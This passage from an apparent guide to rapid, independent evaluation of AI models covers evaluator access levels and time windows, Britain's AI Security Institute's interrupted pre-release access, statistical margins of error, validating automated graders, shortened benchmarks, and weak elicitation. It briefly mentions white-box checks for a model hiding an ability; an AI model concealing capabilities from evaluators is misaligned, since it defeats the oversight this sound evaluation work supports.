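If evaluators get access before release, the company can still fix a fault they find or postpone the launch. The model may change before then, so evaluators ideally get more than one version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Evaluators can prepare their tests on an early version and repeat the important ones on the version that people will use.

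Some developers also give evaluators a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters around it. When an ordinary model declines to explain how to attack a hospital's network, evaluators can't tell whether it is unable or unwilling. With the safeguards off, failure is better evidence of inability, although weak elicitation can still make a model look less capable than it is. Success shows what the model can do, but doesn't establish what an ordinary customer could get it to do. The AI Security Institute's network test has this limit because, as Help Net Security notes, the Institute ran it with the safeguards disabled.

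The deepest access is to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues call partial access "grey-box" and full access "white-box". With grey-box access, evaluators may see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, which can save a lot of repetition. Suppose a model would pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. A tester who asks 20 times will usually see between 10 and 18 right answers, while one who can see the probabilities can read off the 70% directly. The team still needs enough different questions. With white-box access, evaluators can examine and alter the model's internal activity, for instance to look for signs that it is hiding an ability. Charnock and colleagues write that this has worked best on models whose internals are public, and that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed ones.

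Evaluators should record whatever access they get in enough detail for a reader to know which of these situations applies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results.

### Access levels and independence

Having "access to the model" can mean very different things, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model, time, and information from the company.

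| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, including versions with fewer safeguards, and a view of the model's written reasoning | The model's standing instructions and tools, topics in its training data, how well its filters perform, and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
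| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluators' own data, and a view of word probabilities | Also technical settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Also full access to internal activity and filters | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

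The levels reflect Charnock and colleagues' reading of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not specify what counts as appropriate, so other readings are possible. They also had to rely on what companies and evaluators had made public. They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading developers, because existing technical and legal safeguards could address most of the security risks.

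Even AL1, the lowest level on this scale, gives far more access than most rapid evaluators have. AL1 and a public phone app both provide black-box access, but AL1 also includes several versions of an unreleased model and a month to test them. A campaign group with only the public app has less access than AL1, which matters mainly if its claim is about dangerous abilities.

The levels describe what evaluators can see, but evaluators also need freedom to choose their tests and publish what they find. AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. Evaluators need enough technical access for the property they are testing, which means at least being able to ask the model open-ended questions and ideally seeing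 its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented, and be open about how they worked. Charnock and colleagues add that the standard recommends sharing the model's standing instructions, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant.

Adan and colleagues think such conditions leave out the earlier question of whether evaluators can get and keep adequate access on their own terms. They distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computers, money and model access it depends on. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself.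 They also studied twelve African evaluation projects. No project that controlled its design but not its resources was rated more than partially independent. The sample is small and the ratings are the researchers' own, but the finding is plausible because evaluators who need a company's permission for their next test have a reason to be lenient in the current one.

By that standard, a charity that pays for its own subscriptions can be more independent than a government institute with early access to models, because it has much less to lose. A developer could still close its accounts, though, and researchers who probe models also risk legal threats. Adan and colleagues point to calls for a legal "safe harbour" to protect them. A team should therefore read the terms of service before it starts and avoid relying on free credits from the company it is testing.

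### How long evaluators get

Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, they give one week in one place and less than a week in another. They found no leading developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. In the United States, a 2026 executive order provides for up to 30 days. Because this is a maximum rather than a minimum like the Code's, evaluators could still be given only a week.

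According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a harness suited to the model or repeat failed tests. They can still use public benchmarks, basic prompts and quick red-teaming, but these tend to reveal only the obvious problems. Skipping the longer steps also makes it harder to tell whether a poor result came from the model or the test.

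Repeating failed tests is probably the most serious loss of time. The median network attack took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, so a team that discovers a fault at the end of one such run has lost more than a third of a five-day (120-hour) window. Running several copies at once doesn't help if they all have the same fault. Teams can protect themselves by trying the whole test on an older model before the window opens and by keeping the last day free for repeats.

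Charnock and colleagues also explain why developers might prefer short windows. A company wants to meet its release date, has to assign staff to supervise the evaluators, and may worry that trade secrets or ways around its safeguards will leak. The model may also change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer apply to the released version.

The concern about staff is reasonable, especially for a company that deals with several outside teams at once, although Charnock and colleagues suggest that a dedicated contact person and standard terms would reduce the work. The release date is harder to accept because the company sets it, even if under pressure from competitors. Because models change, it makes sense to test both an early version and the final one, but that is a weak reason to give evaluators only a week with either.

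Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. Access to word probabilities, for example, reduces the number of times a team needs to repeat a test. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a short window makes extra information less valuable, since nobody has time to read it. A company that hands over hundreds of pages on Monday and wants results by Friday is less open than it appears.

### Britain's access in 2026

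Some regulators may get legal powers to demand access. The EU's AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would specify that access includes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that host it and every kind of access that the developer's employees have.

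Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it depends on developers' goodwill. That goodwill proved unreliable on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute for testing. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the institute's director wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The director's letter also confirmed that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it.

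Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited anonymous sources, and neither company had replied to ITPro's request for confirmation when ITPro published its article. It is still unclear how much access the institute lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the United States, while The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days.

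On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had spent weeks talking to the United States and the developers to keep its early access. The announcement did not name every model, and its one example was from Google, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The network test published in December is better evidence about OpenAI, because the institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled. It does not show what access the institute has to Anthropic's newest models.

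Narayan himself said that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Seventeen days is longer than many rapid evaluations last, so a team that hopes for early access should write a second plan that needs only the public product, and set a date for switching to that plan. The second plan has to leave out any claim that the public product can't support.

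### The committee's method

In the invented voting example, the evaluators have nine days left. They decide to ask the free public version of each assistant open-ended questions, because the committee's claim is about what voters read when they ask for help.

A multiple-choice test would be faster, but voters don't give the apps a list of answers to choose from. The companies' logs would show what people ask, but there is no time to negotiate access. The evaluators decide against using the programming interfaces because the apps may search the web before answering, and a link to an official page could prevent a serious error. They don't need safeguards turned off or access to the models' internals, since neither would tell them more about what voters see. They also don't need the companies' cooperation, so no company can delay the test or limit what they publish.

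Collecting answers through the apps is slow. Asking three assistants 60 questions five times each produces 900 answers. At two minutes per answer, this takes 30 hours, or one working day for four people. The evaluators start a new conversation for every question and turn off any memory of earlier chats, so that one answer can't influence the next. On the second day, they check how many messages a free account allows, in case they have to spread the work over several days.

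That afternoon, two former election officials use any approach they like to try to get dangerous advice from each assistant. The evaluators will report any such advice as something the assistant has given at least once. They keep these answers out of the 900 because questions chosen for their difficulty would raise the error rate.

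## Sample sizes, margins of error and automated grading

The precision of a test result depends on how many answers the evaluators collected and how much those answers overlap. Grading mistakes add error that collecting more answers doesn't reduce. Many researchers leave all of this out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

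### What a small sample can support

Evaluators usually express uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, if its assumptions hold. Half the width of the interval is the margin of error. For a rate p measured on n independent answers, the usual formula for the margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is largest when p is 50%, so 50% is the cautious value to plan with. Halving the margin requires four times as many answers, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

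| Independent answers | Margin if the rate is 50% | Margin if the rate is 10% | Highest plausible rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 8 points | 6% |
| 100 | 10 points | 6 points | 3% |
| 400 | 5 points | 3 points | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 2 points | 0.3% |

The last column matters for claims that a system never does something. Suppose a tester asks a medical chatbot 50 questions and it never recommends a dangerous dose. If it actually did so 6% of the time, the chance of 50 safe answers in a row would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%, so a true rate near 6% is only just plausible and much higher rates are not. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/n after n tries with no failures. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 tries without a failure. A campaigner who reports that a chatbot "passed all 50 tests" has not ruled out a dangerous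 answer for one user in twenty.

The closer the true rate is to a threshold, the more answers evaluators need to show which side of it the rate is on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to do a power analysis where possible, calculating beforehand how many questions would give them a good chance of detecting a difference that matters. If the threshold is 5% and the true rate is 10%, fewer than 200 independent answers give a four-in-five chance of showing that the rate is above the threshold. If the true rate is 6%, the same chance requires about 4,000, more than most teams could collect in a fortnight.

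National institutes face the same limits. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the international test of AI agents to which Kenya's institute contributed tasks. Each of the two main models got 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points was only about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures. At the larger model's average pass rate of 46%, the margin of error for 156 tasks is about 8 percentage points.

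### Why the usual formula fails on small tests

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can be poor when a test has few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions, using imaginary models whose true accuracy they knew. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

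A shortfall of 2.5 points is tolerable, but the formula does much worse when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%, because it uses that rate to calculate the uncertainty. If a chatbot makes no errors in 20 questions, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though 20 questions can't prove that the chatbot never makes errors. If it makes one error, the interval runs from about −5% to 15%, although an error rate can't be negative.

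The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It considers every possible true rate and keeps those that would make the observed result unsurprising. For an observed rate p and n answers, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For one error in 20, this gives 1% to 24%. For no errors in 20, it gives 0% to 16%. (The rule of three gives 15% because it puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong at the upper end.)

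Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. After s errors in n answers, the updated beliefs follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For one error in 20, the interval is again 1% to 24%. Standard free software calculates both intervals, so even a team with no statistician has little reason to use the older formula on a small test.

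Evaluators should be wary of the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test's own results. Bowyer and colleagues found that its confidence intervals were too narrow on small tests. Arawjo found the same problem in nearly all cases below 100 items and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals. He also designed his software to give no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which is a sensible minimum for reporting a percentage.

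A large test can have very few questions in some categories. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath, a set of about 300 hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. A claim about one category needs an interval calculated from that category's questions alone.

### Repeated questions and new questions

In the invented voting example, suppose an automated grader flags 60 of the first assistant's 300 answers (20%) as seriously wrong. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.5 points. But the 300 answers come from only 60 questions, each asked five times. An assistant that gets the registration deadline wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so a second answer to the same question adds less information than an answer to a new one.

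The correlation between answers to the same question measures how much they overlap. At 0, every repeat is as good as a new question, and at 1, the repeats add nothing. Suppose it is 0.5. The effective sample size is then

300 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 100.

With 100 effective answers, the margin is 7.8 points, so the flagged rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. (The Wilson interval is 13% to 29%.) Here is how other designs would compare, with the same flagged rate and correlation:

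| Design | Answers collected | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60 questions, once each | 60 | 10.1 points |
| 60 questions, five times each | 300 | 7.8 points |
| 60 questions, ten times each | 600 | 7.5 points |
| 300 questions, once each | 300 | 4.5 points |

Increasing the repeats from five to ten would take another ten hours of typing per assistant and cut the margin of error by 0.3 points. Seah and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the cybersecurity half of their exercise, where the uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

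New questions would help far more, but someone has to establish the legally correct answer to each one. A few repeats are still worth having because they show how consistent a system is. In one set of 79 cybersecurity tasks, one model solved 45 of them in some attempts but not in others. Running those tasks only once would have shown little about whether the model could do them reliably.

The committee needs the 7.8-point margin because voters will ask questions other than the 60 in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the committee cared only about these 60 questions, the margin would be 3.2 points, because the only remaining uncertainty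 would come from variation in the assistant's answers to them. According to NIST, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy, so a league table that is right about the test may not show which model would do better on other questions.

Dividing by an effective sample size is a rough method. A more thorough method is to fit a mixed model, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the performance of each system together. When NIST tried this on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, it often produced narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a basic mixed model, in which each prompt has its own baseline, to handle repeated runs of the same prompt.

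With few questions, the usual correction for related answers can also give intervals that are too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. Evaluators should check that any specialised tool accounts for related answers. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), for example, proposes a method for low-budget tests but lists as a limitation that it ignores the shared difficulty of answers to the same question.

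### What the margin leaves out

All these intervals assume that a repeat of the test would use the same prompt wording, settings and grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) argues that rephrasing a prompt, changing the grading model or changing the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) can shift results enough to reverse a conclusion. Standard intervals leave out this variation, so they understate the uncertainty, and the problem gets worse as the sample grows.

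Suppose the choice of wording typically moves an assistant's error rate by 3 points in either direction, and the reported margin of error leaves this out. With 100 independent answers and a 20% error rate, the reported margin is 7.8 points and the real one is 9.8, so the omission matters little. With 10,000 answers, the reported margin falls to 0.8 points, but the real one is still 5.9, because more answers to the same wording don't reduce the uncertainty that wording adds.

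The effect of these choices seems to vary. In the institutes' cybersecurity tests, changing the agent's instructions had no significant effect on its success rate. A higher temperature made one model less successful but didn't affect the other. A team can check this with little effort by wording a few of its questions in two or three ways and seeing whether the rate changes. It can also reword each question for every repeat, so that the variation between repeats includes some of the effect of wording.

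### Checking an automated grader

The voting evaluators have 900 answers to mark. If each answer takes three minutes, two people marking all of them independently would need 90 hours in total. An automated grader can finish the same evening, so the evaluators use one and ask the two former election officials to check a sample of its grades.

Evaluators who use automated grading do need to check it. In the institutes' joint exercise, two language models graded how agents had handled tasks involving fraud or the leaking of private information, and people then graded the same tasks. The larger model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Mandarin Chinese both models were stricter than people, but in most languages they were too lenient. For instance, when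 an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted a failure because the agent had partly complied, while a model sometimes recorded a pass.

These figures probably overstate how often a grader would misjudge short answers about voting. Seah and colleagues report less disagreement in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, although that exercise used different models and tasks. The human marks weren't perfect either, since annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful. But a committee can't rely on a grader that is wrong about a quarter of the answers to determine whether an error rate is above 5%.

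A subject expert checks an automated grader by marking a random sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. A convenience sample, such as the first 50 answers or those that looked interesting, may be easier or harder to mark than the rest. Two experts should mark the sample independently and then settle their disagreements. If they can't agree on what counts as a serious error, the grader's instructions are probably unclear. The institutes had to rewrite their first grading instructions, which described only failures, to define passes as well.

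The team should keep any answers it uses to improve the grader's instructions out of the sample that measures the grader's accuracy. Otherwise the grader will look more accurate than it is, because its instructions were adjusted to fit those answers. Arawjo notes that tools for building such graders rarely keep the two sets apart.

Suppose the officials mark 200 answers drawn at random from the 900, which takes each of them ten hours. They find 40 seriously wrong and 160 acceptable. The grader had flagged 34 of the 40 wrong answers (85%) and 8 of the 160 acceptable ones (5%).

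The evaluators should report both figures, because overall agreement can be misleading. This grader agrees with the officials on 93% of answers, but if only 3% of answers were wrong, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the officials on 97%.

### Correcting the flagged rate

With those two figures, the evaluators can estimate the true error rate. If the true rate is t, the grader flags 85% of the wrong answers and 5% of the others:

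flagged rate = 0.85 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t) = 0.05 + 0.80 × t.

Turning this round gives

t = (flagged rate − 0.05) / 0.80.

For the first assistant, that is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 18.75%. The correction is small because the false alarms and missed errors nearly cancel out. Applying the same formula to both ends of the original interval gives roughly 9% to 29%, which is wider than the original because the formula divides by 0.80.

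This range is calculated as if the 85% and the 5% were exact, but both are estimates from a sample. Given 34 out of 40, the true catch rate could be from about 71% to 93%. Given 8 out of 160, the true false-flag rate could be from about 3% to 10%. Allowing for both widens the range to about 8% to 29%. The ten hours each official spent marking the 200 answers were worthwhile, because marking only 50 in the same proportions would have given a range of about 6% to 32%, with its lower end close to the committee's threshold of 5%.

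The committee will support the rule if even one assistant fails, so there are three chances of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of error and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 14%. The standard remedy is to widen each interval slightly. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for a set of intervals. Here it gives about 6% to 32%, which still puts the first assistant just above the threshold.

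The correction matters much more when errors are rare. Suppose the grader had flagged 6% of an assistant's answers instead of 20%. The corrected rate would be (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 1.25%, which is below the 5% threshold even though the raw rate is above it, because about five in every six flags would be false alarms. The true rate could still be anywhere from 0% to about 9%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the grader, so the evaluators would have to call the result inconclusive.

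If the grader flags fewer than 5% of answers, the formula gives a negative number. This can happen by chance, or because the grader's false-flag rate is lower on these answers than on the sample. Either way, the grader is too inaccurate to measure errors that rare.

In such cases a person can check every flagged answer. Six per cent of 300 is 18 answers, which is less than an hour's work. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find errors the automated grader missed, so somebody also has to mark a random sample of the answers it didn't flag.

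Evaluators can also use the officials' marks for prediction-powered inference, which the International Network suggests and Arawjo has adapted for small tests. In its simplest form, this method takes the average difference between the human marks and the grader's marks on the random sample and applies it to everything the grader marked. In the example, the grader flagged 42 of the 200 sampled answers and the officials found 40 wrong, so the evaluators would subtract one percentage point from the flagged rate for all 900 answers. To correct the rate for a single assistant, they would use only the marks on that assistant's answers.

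A more refined version gives the grader's marks less weight when they are unreliable. How much a grader helps depends on the squared correlation between its marks and the human ones. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worthwhile if this figure is above 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, adding the grader's marks is like having about one and a half times as many human marks. The grader in the example scores about 0.6. The method assumes that the human-marked sample is random, and it works badly with very few human marks.

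### Comparing two assistants

The grader flags 78 of the second assistant's 300 answers, or 26%, compared with 20% for the first. These figures alone don't establish that the second assistant is worse.

If the evaluators had asked each assistant a different set of 60 questions, they would have to add the uncertainties of the two rates. With effective samples of 100 each, the margin on the difference is

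1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 100) = 11.6 points.

The second assistant could be anywhere from 6 points better to 18 points worse than the first, so the test shows neither that one is better nor that they are equally good.

Both assistants answered the same questions, so the evaluators can compare them question by question. Some questions are hard for every assistant, such as what happens when a voter moves house a week before the deadline. That shared difficulty raises both error rates but cancels out of the difference between them. The variance (the square of the standard error) of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the two results rise and fall together. According to tidyverse's software documentation, ignoring the covariance can hide a real difference.

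If the two assistants' error rates on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference falls from 11.6 points to 8.2. The interval then runs from the second assistant being 2 points better to it being 14 points worse. This still includes zero, so the evaluators can't say that the second assistant is worse. To bring the margin down to 6 points, they would need about 114 shared questions, or about 226 per assistant if each answered separate questions. Pairing requires nothing extra, so any team that wants to compare assistants should plan for it.

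Researchers disagree about the best way to compare two systems' yes-or-no results on the same questions when each question is asked only once. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation. In Arawjo's simulations, an older formula by the statisticians Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to run. A team in a hurry can use either, since both are better than comparing two separate error bars by eye.

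The evaluators also have to check whether the grader's error rates are the same for both assistants. If they are, correcting for the errors widens the gap from 6 points to 7.5 and the margin of error in proportion, so the conclusion stays the same. But if the grader wrongly flags 12% of the second assistant's acceptable answers and 5% of the first's, perhaps because the second's are longer, that would be enough to produce the whole gap even if the assistants' true error rates were equal. Arawjo lists several known grader biases of this sort: preferences for longer answers, confident answers, answers in a particular position and a model's own writing.

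High agreement between an automated grader and human graders protects against false findings less than one would expect. Researchers often report a good agreement score and then run ordinary statistical tests on the automated grader's marks. In Arawjo's simulations with marks on a five-point scale, this practice was most likely to produce false findings when the agreement score was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level usually described as "almost perfect". A plausible explanation is that random mistakes hide a grader's bias, so when a grader makes fewer of them, even a small bias can look like a real difference. With right-or-wrong marks, better agreement reduced false findings but did not eliminate them.

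Arawjo concludes that nobody should ever run tests on uncorrected marks. That may be too strict when a result is so far from the threshold that no plausible bias could matter, but it seems right for a close comparison. The voting evaluators should at least split their 200 marked answers by assistant. With about 67 answers per assistant, they could spot a large difference in how the grader treats the assistants, but not a small one.

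### Shortened benchmarks

When a policymaker wants to know how a new model compares with others in general, and writing new questions would take too long, the team can use an existing benchmark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short. But some benchmarks have thousands of questions, and long tasks can cost hundreds of dollars per attempt, so testers look for ways to run only part of a benchmark.

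The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to take a random sample of its questions. *StatEval* (2025), a benchmark of statistical knowledge, has 22,262 foundational questions. Its shortened version has 1,000 of them, drawn in proportion from each branch of the subject and each academic level so that no group is left out by accident. This cuts the number of questions by more than 95%, but raises the margin of error at a score of 50% from about 0.7 percentage points to about 3. For most policy questions, the reduction in work easily justifies the lost precision.

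Item response theory, which comes from the design of school and university exams, offers a larger saving. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability and on two properties of the question:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))).

Discrimination, a, measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. If P is the model's chance of answering correctly, the information the question gives about the model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P). This is highest when P is 50%. A question that the model has a 95% chance of getting right is about a fifth as informative, because the tester already knows the likely result.

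To shorten a benchmark this way, researchers collect the results of many earlier models on the full set. They estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones, then keep the most informative questions. A tester then runs a new model on the short set, estimates its ability from which questions it got right, and predicts its score on the full benchmark.

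The raw percentage on the short set means little by itself and should not be reported as the model's accuracy. The short set leaves out most of the very easy and very hard questions, so a model that would score 85% on the full benchmark might score 60% on the short one.

The prediction can also go wrong when the new model is unlike the earlier ones, because the method assumes that roughly the same questions are difficult for all models. But difficulty depends on who is taking the test. In GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA, NIST's estimates of how difficult the questions were for the 22 models were only weakly related to the human question writers' difficulty labels. A model trained in a new way might similarly do well on questions that were hard for earlier models and miss some that they always got right.

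If a much stronger model gets nearly every question in the short set right, the tester learns that it is better than its predecessors, but not by how much. The method is also bad at finding rare failures. The first questions it drops are those that every earlier model answered safely, because they provide no information about ability. The tester would therefore not notice if a new model had become dangerous on one of those topics.

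The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice. In the meantime, a team can check a short version by also running the new model on perhaps 100 random questions that it leaves out. If the short version predicts a score of 90% on those questions and the model gets 70%, the team should use a random sample of the full benchmark instead. A random sample needs more questions for the same precision, but its margin of error is valid even if the new model is very different from the old ones.

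## How haste makes a test measure the wrong thing

One well-documented success is enough to show that a model can do a task, however crude the test. But a failure is evidence of inability only if the tester tried hard to get the model to succeed. A model that finds no security hole in a hospital's booking software may lack the ability, or it may have needed a clearer prompt, more time or a tool that the tester didn't provide.

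Even experienced teams can rarely rule out a harmful capability. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally not yet good enough to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies, partly on whether they show that the company tries as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as likely attackers would. One policy scored 50% on this criterion. It lists techniques such as better prompts, further training and tools, but doesn't explain why they would be enough or which attackers the company had in mind.

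A success also doesn't count if the model remembered the answer from its training data or broke the rules to get it, because neither shows that the model has the ability being tested.

Rate claims are vulnerable to bias, which is error that pushes every result in the same direction. Imagine a benefits chatbot that gets 14% of real enquiries wrong but only 8% of the tidy questions a team has written. If the team collects 100 answers and finds 8 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%, which still includes the true rate. If it collects 1,000 and finds 80 errors, the interval runs from about 6.5% to 10%, which doesn't. The larger test is more likely to mislead a minister because it looks more certain. On average,

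(total error)² = bias² + (sampling error)².

With a bias of 6 points, collecting ten times as many answers reduces the typical total error only from 6.6 points to 6.1. The team would do better to spend the time reading transcripts, the full records of the system's inputs and outputs. If a fault affects a tenth of the answers, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one affected answer.

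### Weak elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model did surprisingly badly on it. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed it to keep the reasoning and to summarise long records instead of cutting them, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it says it uses both settings in its own products.

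Several small handicaps can add up. In Gringras's example, nine choices, such as the prompt and the tools, each reduce a model's performance by 5%. Together they leave it with 63% of its original performance, or 39% if each reduction is 10%. The calculation assumes that the choices don't affect one another, which Gringras acknowledges is a simplification.

Rapid evaluators often test a model in the week of its release, when technical faults are most common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, tested several open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others refused requests because they had received too many at once. For this experiment Epoch scored these errors as failures, and some models' results fell substantially. The hosts ran a newer model noticeably worse than an established one. A hurried team that looks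 only at overall scores could easily report such faults as the model's mistakes.

Blank replies, answers that stop in mid-sentence and scores far below published ones are all reasons to suspect weak elicitation. The fastest check is to ask somebody who knows the model well to spend an hour or two trying to get it to pass ten tasks it failed, using better settings but no hints about the answers. If it then passes three or four, the team has underestimated the model and should change the setup before running the full test. If it still fails all ten, that is some evidence that the model can't do the tasks, but a check this small can't prove it.

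### Testing something the public doesn't use

Hurried testers often choose whichever version of a product is cheapest or easiest to automate, then report the result under the product's name. For instance, they might test the paid version without web search when most users have the free version with search turned on.

Academic papers have the same problem. Gringras found that only 21.2% of papers that were available in full text and tested reasoning models (which can work through a problem before answering) disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. In a hypothetical example from Gringras, researchers test a small, older model with no reasoning or web search, and their abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis. The researchers measured their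 model correctly, but a doctor who reads the headline learns almost nothing about the product she uses.

Testers can also be wrong about which settings they used. Epoch found that one hosting route didn't pass on the chosen reasoning level for one of OpenAI's open models, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. If a setting that ought to matter makes no difference, testers should check that the system received it.

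Before testing starts, someone outside the team can open the product as a typical user would and ask five of the test questions. The team then compares the replies with its own and notes the version shown, the account type, the date, and whether search and memory are on. This takes about 15 minutes. The wording will normally vary, but sources or warnings that appear in only one set of replies suggest that the team is testing a different setup from the one typical users have.

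### When the harness drives the score

In September 2026, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, four of which appear here:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
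| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and shortens long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. Using the adapter made more difference than changing the reasoning setting. Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

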